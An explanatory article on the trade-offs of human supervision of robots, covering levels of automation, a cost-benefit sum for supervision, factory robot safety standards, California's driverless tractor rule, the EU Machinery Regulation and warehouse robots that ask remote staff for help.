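# When human supervision of robots is worth its cost in speed

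## What supervising a robot gains and what it costs

A person supervises a robot by monitoring it while it works, with the power to approve, correct or stop what it does. People supervise machines as different as factory arms, driverless cars and missile batteries. A supervisor can prevent harm that the robot would have done alone, but also takes time, draws wages and makes mistakes. Whether supervision is worthwhile depends heavily on the task.

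If a robot arm on an underwater vehicle is trying to unscrew a nut on the seabed and the nut will not turn, the arm can stop with its gripper closed. Nothing gets worse while an operator on the ship studies the camera picture and chooses what to try next. The US Navy's Triton, a large surveillance drone, has less time when another aircraft comes towards it. The two aircraft close on each other quickly, and the radio link and data processing use up part of the time that is left. In a volume on unmanned aircraft, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, conclude that Triton's avoidance manoeuvre has to be onboard and automated. The pilot on the ground should learn of it as soon as possible afterwards.

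When does human supervision prevent more harm than it causes? If waiting for a person would defeat the robot's purpose, what can replace the supervisor?

### Approval, veto and help on request

Under approval, the robot proposes an action and waits for a person's consent. Under a veto, it acts unless a person stops it. With help on request, it works alone and calls a person when it is unsure.

Under both approval and veto, the robot chooses and the person has the last word. If the person is slow, distracted or absent, a robot that needs approval does nothing, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. Endsley and Kiris made this distinction in 1995, separating "consensual" artificial intelligence, which acts once the human concurs, from "monitored" artificial intelligence, which the human can only veto. MITRE, a US research organisation, summarises their scheme in a paper on aviation automation.

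Much of the literature uses the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" for roughly the same distinction. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines such terms using oracle machines, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can ask an outside source a question during a calculation and continue with the answer. A robot that calls for help closely resembles one, except that in the theory the answer is immediate and always correct. Most of the drawbacks of supervision arise because human answers take time and can be wrong.

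Supervision makes a robot wait mainly when a person must approve its decisions or when it asks for help. Suppose a robot makes 600 decisions in a shift and each approval takes ten seconds. It stands idle for 100 minutes, nearly all of them spent on decisions that were already right. If it instead asks for help on only 12 of the 600, it is idle for two minutes at ten seconds a call. Each call will probably take longer than that, though, because the person hasn't been following the work.

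A veto adds little or no delay. Some designs hold the action back for a short, fixed interval so that a person can object. The drawback is that somebody has to watch all the time and catch the error before the robot completes the action.

People can supervise robots remotely. In remote assistance, a person gives the robot advice or answers, but the robot controls its own movements. In teleoperation, the person controls the movements directly. Both add latency, the time a signal takes to travel between robot and person. Latency hurts teleoperation more because the operator steers by an out-of-date picture, while a robot waiting for an answer can often stand still until it arrives.

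### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for these arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how operators could share with a computer the work of remotely controlling underwater vehicles. The scale has ten levels, from a computer that does nothing to one that ignores the human. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces the simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. The right-hand column below matches that version to the forms of supervision.

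| Level | What the computer does | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for objection, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Can stop only what is still under way |
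| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | As at level 7, if the person asks in time |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so decides | As at level 7, if the computer reports in time |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None |

A robot that calls for help works at one of the high levels most of the time and drops to a low one when it is unsure, so help on request is a rule for moving between rows rather than a row of its own. Inagaki calls designs of this general kind adaptive automation, in which control passes between human and machine according to set criteria, such as changes in the surroundings, the operator's workload or the operator's performance.

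Triton's avoidance manoeuvre is at level 7 on the scale, since the drone acts and then informs its pilot. Airliners deal with the same hazard at level 4. Their traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) calls out an instruction such as "climb", and Inagaki notes that the pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. They may disregard an instruction if they are certain it is wrong, which matters because TCAS occasionally gives unnecessary ones. Part of the reason for the difference is surely that airline pilots sit in the cockpit and do not have to wait for a radio link.

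A single level of automation for a whole robot is much less informative than a level for each function, because a robot does many things and needs a person for only some of them. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split an automated system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can set a different level for each. A surveillance robot might gather and sort its pictures without supervision but still need approval before it touches anything.

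Two of Inagaki's examples from aviation show why the split matters. During take-off, an airliner may suppress the bell for an engine fire until it reaches a certain height, for instance 400 feet, so that the alarm does not distract the pilots. Acquiring information is highly automated here, although people still carry out most of the actions. In the second example, a Boeing 757 was descending near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 when a warning of high ground sounded. The pilots applied full thrust at once, but they had extended the speed brake earlier and did not stow it, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction of the brake could have prevented the accident. It is hard to think of a situation in which a pilot would want full thrust and the speed brake together, so leaving that step to the pilots gained nothing, even though their control of the flight as a whole was valuable.

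The right level also changes with the task and the moment. Pilots usually control both course and altitude at take-off, often hand altitude to the automation during the climb, hand over both during the cruise, and may take back one or both for the landing. Inagaki points out that a designer who had to assign each function permanently would have only four options, none of them practical.

*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers and found that 238 used "autonomous" or a related word only as a label. Of the 235 that stated or implied a definition, 178 treated autonomy as the absence of a human operator. The review instead proposes six forms of autonomy, and it separates how little the operator does from how much the robot does towards a goal of its own. The operator of a teleoperated robot is busy while the robot contributes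 little, but a drone swarm and its operator are typically both busy. More activity by the robot therefore does not always mean less work for the person.

### The value of supervising one decision

Since the level can differ from one decision to the next, it makes sense to count gains and costs for one decision at a time. The following sum is a simplification for comparing tasks, and no published formula:

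net value = p·h·L − (1 − p)·q·M − c·t − w

The gain from supervision is p·h·L, where p is the probability that the robot is wrong, h is the probability that the supervisor then corrects the error, and L is the loss each correction avoids. The supervisor can also make a false intervention, an action or answer that turns a correct robot decision into a wrong one. The robot is right with probability 1 − p, and in that case a false intervention happens with probability q and causes a loss M. Each of the t seconds of delay costs c, and the supervisor's labour costs w.

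*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a similar calculation for choosing whether a human or a machine should detect failures. The user enters each one's chances of a miss and of a false alarm, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure, then chooses the option with the better expected value. The paper compares two candidates for one job, whereas a robot's supervisor usually works in addition to the robot, so the calculation for supervision needs separate terms for delay and wages.

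The numbers in this example are invented. L and M are both 10,000, in any currency. The supervisor catches 80% of the robot's errors (h = 0.8) and spoils one correct decision in 200 (q = 0.005). Delay and labour together cost 3 per decision, for example ten seconds at 0.20 a second plus 1 for wages. If the robot is wrong once in 100 decisions (p = 0.01), the supervisor saves an average of 80 per decision and loses 49.50 through false interventions. After delay and labour, the net gain is 27.50.

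Then the manufacturer improves the robot so that it is wrong only once in 200 decisions (p = 0.005). The saving halves to 40. False interventions now cost 49.75, slightly more than before, because there are more correct decisions to spoil. Supervision now makes a net loss of 12.75 per decision, even though the supervisor is as good as last year. With these numbers, supervision breaks even at p = 0.0066, or about one error in 152 decisions.

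Delay, the usual complaint about supervision, adds little to its cost in this example. Removing the costs of both delay and labour would move the turning point only to 0.0062. Nearly all of the cost comes from the supervisor's own mistakes, so the most useful thing a designer can do is make those mistakes rarer or less costly. One way is to allow the supervisor only to stop the robot. If the robot has a safe fallback, a state it can reach by itself and in which waiting does no harm, a needless stop might cost 100 instead of 10,000. The better robot, with p = 0.005, would then be worth supervising again, at a gain of about 36.50 per decision. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so M stays high.

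Help on request also changes the sum, because the person sees only the decisions the robot refers. Suppose the better robot makes 1,000 decisions, five of them wrong. Having a person approve all 1,000 loses 12,750. If the robot instead calls for help on 50 decisions that include four of the five errors, the chance of error within those 50 is 8%. Each call then gains 591, for a total of 29,550. The fifth error goes uncaught because nobody reviews that decision. The gain depends on the robot's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong. If it picked its 50 calls at random, the supervisor would lose an average of 12.75 on each, the same as when approving every decision.

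The value of h is also open to doubt. It is always below 1. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied three cases of people relying too much on automated systems and concluded that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors. h also probably falls as the robot gets better. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them, and criticized the usual practice of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. A person who meets such conditions twice a year gets little practice in handling them. The National Academies add that people become less effective at detailed, repetitive tasks over time, and watching a nearly faultless robot is very repetitive. In the example with p = 0.01, a fall in h from 0.8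 to 0.5 turns the gain of 27.50 into a loss of 2.50.

### Time budget and response time

So far the supervisor has always had time to act. The time budget is the interval between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when harm can still be prevented. The response time is how long the supervisor needs to notice, understand, decide and act, including latency. If the response time exceeds the time budget, h is zero, however skilled the supervisor is. Supervision then gains nothing and costs 52.50 per decision in the example with p = 0.01.

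This is a second condition alongside the sum, and favourable numbers elsewhere cannot make up for failing it. In its guidance on human control of autonomous systems, the University of York states the requirement more broadly, saying that people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. Time is the hardest of these to supply. Training helps with knowledge and skill, but a driver who has stopped watching the road still needs some seconds to take over, and a supervisor with many robots may be busy with one when another needs help.

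When time is short, requiring approval is worse than the sum suggests. The term c·t treats every second of delay as equally harmful, which is reasonable for the arm on the seabed. For Triton, the first second of waiting might do no harm, but a later one might lose the aircraft. Waiting for approval can also delay a correct manoeuvre until it is too late, causing the collision that the supervisor was there to prevent. A veto at least lets the robot make that manoeuvre without waiting.

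Design partly determines the time budget. A vehicle that moves at ten metres a second and detects an obstacle 50 metres ahead has five seconds before contact, less the time it needs to brake. At half the speed it has ten seconds and needs less time to brake. A robot's operating limits are the limits designers set in advance on its speed, location, conditions and permitted actions. They can give a supervisor enough time to intervene when there would otherwise be too little. A safe fallback helps more, because once the robot has reached it, the supervisor can take as long as necessary, though the robot's work is still delayed.

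If no such measure helps, as in the last seconds before a mid-air collision, people can exercise effective control only before the robot starts work. The University of York counts this as the other main way to prevent harm, with people assessing whether the technology is safe, legal and ethical, and whether they understand it well enough to deploy it.

### Costs and benefits outside the sum

Expected losses do not capture every reason for keeping a human supervisor. People may want a human to be accountable for a decision, especially a decision to use force, even if the machine makes fewer errors. A patient or passenger may also have consented to a machine only on the condition that a person could step in, and that condition still applies however low the machine's error rate is.

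The calculation can include learning from corrections, but only over a longer period. Each correction can become a training example that lowers p for every later decision. A supervisor who loses 12.75 on each decision this month may make up that loss by the end of the year, so an operator who looks only at single decisions may dismiss the supervisor too early.

In practice, nobody knows a robot's true chance of error, p, exactly, and the uncertainty is greatest for rare events. The probability that the robot makes n independent decisions without an error is (1 − p) to the power n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the robot in the example has an error rate below the turning point of 0.0066 therefore needs about 450 decisions in a row without an error, which are easy to collect. When errors do more harm, supervision stays worthwhile at lower error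 rates, and it is harder to show that it is no longer worthwhile. If the avoidable loss L is 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, with everything else unchanged, the turning point drops to about one error in 15,000 decisions. The operator then needs about 45,000 decisions in a row without an error, all under conditions like those in which the robot will work.

That calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster. A robot that drops a box because its camera is dirty will probably drop the next one too. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this clustering formally, though for software agents rather than robots. In the model, either a human directs the work with help from an AI system, or the AI system works alone. The incident rate is a constant baseline plus a contribution from each past incident, which fades with time. Human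 checking reduces the contributions of past incidents but not the baseline. The model penalizes operation, checking, risk and each handover, and the controller chooses how hard to check and how urgently to switch modes.

The researchers' evidence that incidents cluster comes from two archives of agents' work. They tested predictions on 78 sessions containing 52 incidents in an archive of coding agents' records, and scored 9,017 decisions in the other archive. In both, knowing about earlier incidents improved the prediction of later ones. The researchers acknowledge that the samples are small and the labels in the coding archive are provisional, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

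The results on supervision itself come entirely from simulation. A learned policy that switched between autonomy and human direction scored better than either mode alone, with −93.6 against −98.1 for permanent autonomy and −94.7 against −96.0 for permanent human direction, on the model's own scale of benefits less costs. When the fixed cost of human operation rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline value, the share of time under human direction fell from 76.0% to 13.7% in runs that began with the AI system in charge. The human share rose from 0.9% to 73.6% when the influence of past incidents on new ones increased from half to one and a half times its baseline strength. A moderate change in wages or risk can therefore shift the best amount of supervision from most of the time to very little, at least if checking works as well as the simulator assumes.

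For robots, the most useful idea here is that p, and supervision with it, should rise after a recent error and fall again after a quiet period. However, the model doesn't include the time budget. It assumes that the human sees each incident promptly, and the controller sets only the takeover rate, so the takeover itself comes after a random wait. Yan and colleagues state that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which they leave out. The operator of the seabed arm could use their policy to decide when to look more closely, but it could not help Triton's pilot.

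## Factory robots and driverless tractors

A welding robot in a car factory repeats the same few movements all day and seldom makes a wrong choice. The danger is that someone will walk into its path. A supervisor at a control desk would then often have less than a second to respond, which is too short. Factories therefore rely on fences, sensors and limits on speed and force in an emergency, and people supervise before the robot starts and after it has stopped.

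Driverless farm machines pose the same hazard in places that are much harder to fence. California requires a person at the controls, while the European Union will soon ask for a remote supervisor with very limited powers.

### Fences, stops and force limits

The main international standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, whose third edition appeared in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the finished installation and, according to The Robot Report, emphasizes risk assessment. The new edition also includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for collaborative robots, which share their workspace with people. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, such as an automatic stop when a gate opens, while the 2025 edition requires more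 than 20.

A fence is the simplest safeguard. Its gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Since nobody can reach the robot behind the fence, it can run at full speed with a heavy load. However, the fence takes up floor space, and production halts whenever a worker has to go in.

With a monitored stop, the robot halts as soon as a person enters the shared area, but its motors stay powered. A safety circuit monitors the arm and cuts the power if the arm moves. This suits jobs where a worker steps in every few minutes to load a part, because the robot can resume quickly once the worker leaves.

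Force limiting allows contact between robot and person, but the robot moves so lightly and slowly that a bump or a squeeze stays below a limit for the part of the body it might touch. ISO/TS 15066 sets the limit at 140 newtons for a trapped hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and at only 65 newtons for the face. The tool matters as much as the arm, and no force limit makes it safe for a robot to move a knife near people.

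IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, lists force limiting as one of three types of collaboration in the new edition. The other two are hand guiding, in which a worker leads the arm by a handle, and speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot stays a set distance from the worker.

The standard also sets how reliable the safety circuits must be. IBF Solutions explains that very weak robots are now a separate class with lighter requirements, usually performance level b on a scale from a to e. Other robots must meet higher levels. Level d, long the usual requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A human lookout probably couldn't come close to that. However, the figure covers only failures in the circuit, not mistakes such as pointing a scanner the wrong way.

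### The separation distance

In speed and separation monitoring, a scanner measures the gap between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot must stop before the gap closes. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the smallest gap that is safe. In simplified form:

distance = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + stopping distance + margins

Reaction time runs from the moment the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake. During that time the robot is still moving towards the person at full speed. The person keeps walking until the robot has stopped, so the distance they cover is their speed multiplied by the reaction time plus the braking time. The margins cover measurement errors and the possibility that somebody stretches out an arm before the scanner detects it.

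The table compares a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds with a human supervisor who reacts in 1.5 seconds. In both cases, a person walks at 1.6 m/s, and the robot moves at 1 m/s and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, with margins of 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Sensor, 0.1 s | Supervisor, 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk until the robot stops | 0.64 m | 2.88 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 1.50 m |
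| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 4.73 m |

Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the clear distance needed around the robot. If the robot were a single point in an open hall, relying on the sensor would require about 4 square metres of clear floor, and relying on the supervisor would require about 70. A factory that relied on the supervisor would lose most of the space it saved by removing the fence.

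Even with the robot at a quarter of its full speed, and with the same allowance for braking, the supervisor still needs 3.6 metres, because the other person's walking accounts for most of that distance. To manage with two metres at full speed, the supervisor would have to react within 0.45 seconds every time, throughout a shift in which almost nothing happens.

In a cell laid out for the sensor, a supervisor kept as a backup in case the sensor fails has practically no chance of preventing the harm. The walker is only 1.09 metres away when the robot should begin to brake, and the two would meet about 0.4 seconds later. Only the supervisor's costs therefore remain in the net-value sum.

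### What people still do, and where guards fail

Engineers choose the numbers in that formula before a robot goes into service. They list the tasks around it, the people who might come near and how they could get hurt. They measure how long the arm takes to stop with its heaviest load, and decide whether people in that aisle might move faster than 1.6 m/s. If the factory later fits a heavier gripper, the arm takes longer to stop and the old distance becomes too short. The safety circuits still work as designed and can't detect this error, but a person can find it in an afternoon.

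People also handle restarts, because after a stop a worker may be standing inside the fence, hidden behind a machine. The reset button is usually outside the danger area, in a place with a view of it, and someone presses it after checking that nobody is inside. This approval takes perhaps half a minute, while the robot waits in its safe fallback.

Workers are harder to protect during maintenance and programming, because they often have to be close to a robot that can move. The usual safety practice is to slow the arm to 0.25 m/s and give the worker a three-position switch. The arm moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, so letting go or clenching it stops the movement. At the reduced speed, the arm travels less than 0.4 metres in 1.5 seconds instead of 1.5 metres, which gives the worker some time to react.

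Accident records suggest that maintaining and setting up robots is dangerous. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths over 26 years. In 78% of them, a robot running under its own power struck the worker, and many of those workers were maintaining the robot at the time. In Michigan in 1984, a die-casting operator got past the safety rail around a robot, apparently to clear away scrap metal, and the robot pinned him against a pole. At a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, a robot crushed a young contractor who was helping to set it up inside its cage. He died even though a colleague was working with him from outside the cage.

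Forty-one deaths make a small sample, and the count doesn't show how many people the fences saved or how many hours workers spent on each task, so we can't use it to calculate how much more dangerous maintenance is than production. Still, the pattern fits how guards work. They keep people and moving robots apart, so they fail when the work brings the two together. Cutting the power and locking it off before anyone goes in would help more than a lookout.

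### California's operator rule

ISO 10218 applies only to industrial robots, though ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that its safety principles can be used for other robots. They are hard to apply in a vineyard, where the ground is uneven, leaves hide people, and workers walk between the rows.

Title 8, section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety rules requires self-propelled farm equipment, when moving under its own power, to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* traces the rule to the 1970s. It was meant to prevent rollovers and the practice of jumping off moving machines, which killed and injured field workers. Computers could not yet drive tractors, so regulators were not choosing between them and human drivers.

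Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, enforces the rule and evaluates proposals to change it, while a separate body, the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, decides on them. The board's *Amended Petition Decision* records that the Association of Equipment Manufacturers made the first proposal in November 2018. The association asked the board to allow highly automated and autonomous farm equipment, and the board refused in May 2019.

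In August 2021, Cal/OSHA gave two employers in Northern California a temporary variance, an exemption that let them test a self-driving tractor under mandatory conditions. According to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, the variance could last up to five years unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

Before the trial ended, Monarch Tractor's *Petition for Updated Regulations Related to Operation of Agricultural Equipment* (2021) asked the board to allow "driver optional" tractors without anyone at the controls, within strict safety guidelines. Monarch, the Californian start-up that made the tractor, argued that the existing wording was outdated and ambiguous. Cal/OSHA disagreed and recommended denial. The board's *Proposed Petition Decision* quotes the agency's view that the rule clearly requires an operator and covers self-driving tractors even though it doesn't mention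 them. The board denied the petition by four votes to three in June 2022, as Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor’s Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied* reported.

Cal/OSHA was surely right about the wording, but that is little evidence that the requirement prevents accidents. The objection on behalf of farmworkers was more about evidence. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, the board accepted that the tractors might cut emissions and improve safety, but several members complained that the trial had left out farmworker unions and labour advocacy groups. The chair, David Thomas, said, "You have to have representative workers involved in this at some point."

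This affects the quality of the risk assessment. The people on foot would face most of the danger from a missed detection, and they know where workers kneel, take breaks and cut across rows when no manager is looking. The employers and the manufacturer could easily miss these details if they ran a trial on their own.

The manufacturers had their own evidence, most of it indirect. After the refusal, their association asked the board to reconsider and cited the benefits of autonomy in mining, as RFD-TV's *Groups ask California’s OSHA to reconsider driverless tractors* reported. The comparison favours the manufacturers, because a mine can close its haul roads to people on foot and train everyone who enters. An industry letter of June 2022, summarised by Precision Farming Dealer (2022), described the technology as proven and said EU countries were considering letting makers certify their own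 autonomous farm vehicles. What EU countries were considering is evidence of regulators' opinion. To settle the argument, the board would have needed data on injuries and near misses per hour, with and without a driver, on farms where people work among the machines.

Cal/OSHA later loosened the rule slightly with a memo allowing driverless machines where no workers are in the zone of danger, which Agri-Pulse reads as essentially limiting them to empty fields. By February 2025, the state planned to revisit the ban (Hampton, 2025, *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*), and Cal/OSHA then drafted requirements for autonomous equipment. Employers found them far too restrictive. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* notes that farms in other states already use machines that far exceed what the draft would allow. It also describes "vehement opposition from labor" to driverless equipment, and responds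 that fewer people in the fields would mean fewer cases of heat illness and fewer injuries from physical strain. That is probably true, but it supports automating farm work in general and doesn't address how likely a tractor is to hit the workers who remain.

The state had still not lifted the requirement at the end of August 2026. The 2021 variance would have expired that month without an extension. *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) describes autonomous machines that fight vine disease with ultraviolet lamps, so that organic growers can spray less, and notes that the state code requires a human to direct these machines too. If the requirement keeps a grower spraying, it reduces safety as well as adding to the wage bill.

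Monarch had already closed in April 2026 and sold its technology to Caterpillar, the construction equipment maker. The Los Angeles Times article *This startup was supposed to revolutionize California’s wine industry* (2026) quotes Patrick O'Connor, an organic grower whose tractor often veered off straight paths and damaged his vines. He called it "actually quite dangerous". A rancher who also works for a growers' association had heard that the tractors bumped into things and stopped too slowly. An Idaho dealer who had paid more than $770,000 for ten of them alleged in a lawsuit that they could not drive themselves at all.

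These are complaints, one second-hand and another an untested legal claim, and none includes an accident rate. But they suggest that this tractor's chance of error was much higher than its maker had hoped, and a person at the controls of such a machine may well be worth the wages.

### The EU's remote supervisor

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive written on the assumption that a driver or operator is responsible for a machine's movement. The regulation drops that assumption for "autonomous mobile machinery", defined as machinery with a mode in which all essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction.

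The machine has to keep people safe by itself, much as in a factory. It must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. The control system must perform its safety functions by itself even while carrying out a remote supervisor's order, so an order to start should not override the detection of a person in the way.

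The law requires a supervisory function "where relevant", which must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and position and alert them to dangerous situations that call for intervention. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, so an unnecessary intervention does little harm. Since the regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent", the supervisor needn't watch all the time, and one person could presumably supervise several machines. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

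Under the text, the function may let supervisors act only when they can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. Read literally, this restricts even the stop command, although a supervisor who loses the camera picture has good reason to stop the machine. The sensible reading is that the condition applies to starting and moving, and that the machine should halt by itself when its supervisor loses sight of it.

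The comparison with California is also limited, because the Machinery Regulation excludes agricultural tractors regulated under the EU's separate tractor law, though it covers machinery mounted on them. The Machinery Regulation would normally apply to a small self-propelled robot that weeds or carries lamps, but it might not cover an ordinary tractor with a self-driving system.

Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly through the EU AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission must write them into the machinery rules, and they must apply from 2 August 2028. A UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) lists risk management, data governance and the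 potential for human oversight among the subjects they will cover. In it, the government expects few current machines to meet the high-risk threshold. The amendment doesn't change the supervisory function, but the Commission's additions could supplement it later.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, two European trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), object to the gap before 2028. They imagine a forklift driver whose truck uses AI to detect collisions and brake. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person and does not brake. Ståhl and Romani are concerned about missing safeguards and records, and about who would take the blame. Their invented example also illustrates how little a person on board may help after learning to leave the braking to the machine.

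### Which accidents would a person prevent?

The two rules are easiest to compare one type of accident at a time.

| Accident | Person on board | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Machine overturns | May avoid the slope, but is the likeliest victim | Seldom in time, but nobody is on board |
| Operator falls or jumps off | Is the victim | Nobody is on board |
| Machine detects someone in its path | Slower than automatic braking | Slower still |
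| Machine fails to detect someone in its path | Can stop it if watching the way ahead | Gets no alert, so probably misses it |
| Machine drifts off its row | Can stop it within seconds | Can stop it after an alert |
| Machine restarts while someone clears a blockage | Can check first | Can check by camera, with blind spots |

California's rule was written to prevent the first two kinds of accident, but taking the operator off the machine works better than keeping one on it. A driverless tractor can still roll over, but nobody is on board to be crushed.

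The main reason to keep a person on board is that the sensors may miss a worker. Commercial models travel at 8 to 12 miles an hour, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter. At those speeds a tractor covers 5 to 8 metres in the 1.5 seconds an alert driver needs to react, before it starts to brake. That is often soon enough to avoid hitting someone standing in an open row. If a remote supervisor took five seconds to look at the screen and understand it, the tractor would travel 18 to 27 metres before braking. In practice the delay could be longer, because the system won't send an alert about a worker it hasn't detected.

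How much the driver adds depends on their attention, which is likely to wander once the tractor steers itself. California requires a person to be at the controls, but that doesn't ensure they are paying attention.

Cal/OSHA's condition that no workers be in the danger zone addresses the risk more directly, because it keeps people away from the machine instead of relying on someone to react in time. The Los Angeles Times reports that John Deere's 8R tractor, which a farmer can control from a smartphone, works on large corn, soy and wheat farms, where there are usually few people on foot. Someone must still make sure the field is empty before the tractor starts and stays empty while it runs. Vineyards where crews work alongside the machines can't meet the condition.

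For those crews, the most useful figure would be how often the machine fails to detect a person, compared with how often a driver does. Testers could place dummies among the vines, some kneeling or half hidden by leaves, and farmworkers' representatives could help choose the positions. To be 95% confident that the machine misses fewer than one person in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. A few machines could complete that many encounters in a season.

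## Warehouse and household robots that ask for help

Warehouses suit robots that ask for help because pauses do little harm and most mistakes are reversible. If a warehouse robot picks up two parcels at once, an employee can fix the mistake by hand, whereas a tractor that fails to detect a worker may kill someone. The parcels also stay where they are while the robot waits for advice.

The main difficulty is deciding when the robot is unsure enough to call a person. Unnecessary calls waste the robot's time and the supervisor's, but a robot that calls too rarely makes mistakes that nobody is watching for.

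### One pick in a warehouse

Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* makes the commercial case for robots that ask for help. The company sells vision software for robot arms that pick parcels, along with a remote supervision service. Its chief executive, Erik Nieves, described how the two work together to the trade publication Robotics 24/7 in 2024.

After the robot's arm lifts a parcel and swings away, a fixed camera photographs the remaining pile. Software scores each possible grasp by how likely it is to work. Image processing takes tens of milliseconds, so the next target is usually ready before the arm returns. If the best score falls below a confidence threshold, perhaps because a padded envelope lies half under a box, the robot stops and sends the picture to a remote supervisor, whom the company calls a crew chief. The crew chief chooses the next parcel and the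 robot carries on, which makes this remote assistance rather than teleoperation. A second camera checks that the parcel has landed properly.

The delay appears to be small, based on the company's own figures. According to Plus One Robotics, remote staff stepped in on 3.8 million of 250 million picks by 60 robots, or about one pick in 66. Nieves puts a typical intervention at about six seconds, and the robots have to manage at least 25 picks a minute. A robot working at that minimum speed would still average about 24 picks a minute after interventions, compared with about seven if a crew chief had to approve every pick.

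The company also claims that its staff respond within two to five seconds, that the robot stands still for five to ten seconds, and that remote help is enough in more than 98% of cases. In the other cases, somebody has to walk to the robot, which takes a while in a warehouse of 500,000 square feet. Since each robot calls only about once every three minutes, one crew chief can serve many robots unless several call at once.

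The cost figures are harder to accept. Plus One Robotics calculates that 300,000 interventions would cost $15 million with local staff and $750,000 with remote staff. At that saving of $47.50 each, 3.8 million remote interventions should have saved about $180 million, but the company puts the actual saving for those 60 robots at nearly $5 million in 2023. Perhaps most of the calls would not have needed a visit, because the robot could have tried another parcel. Whatever the reason, the smaller figure is a much safer guide to the value of remote help.

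The robot doesn't have to call for help with every mistake. When it picks up two parcels together, it can put one down, hold the other until the way is clear, and then place it. For the carrier DHL, the company instead runs the conveyor backwards to drop both parcels into a reject bin. An employee deals with them later while the robot goes on picking.

### Setting the threshold

If the supervisor is always right, the sum from the first section implies that a robot should call when the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of the error exceeds the cost of the call. Suppose a call costs $2.50, as the company estimates, and a wrong pick costs $25. The robot should then call whenever the chance of a wrong pick is above 10%, so its confidence threshold should be 0.9.

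A robot can use its confidence to decide when to ask for help only if a confidence of 0.9 means it is right nine times in ten. Learned models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, accounts for this by checking the model's confidence against past cases with known answers.

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied the method to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In their system, KnowNo, a large language model proposes four possible next actions. The system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and reads off the probability the model assigns to each of the five.

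Before the robot starts work, people collect calibration cases, which are situations typical of its job, and mark the right action in each. A case's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action, so a high score means low confidence in the right action. With n cases and a target error rate ε, the cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 19 cases and a 10% error target, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cutoff is the 18th smallest score.

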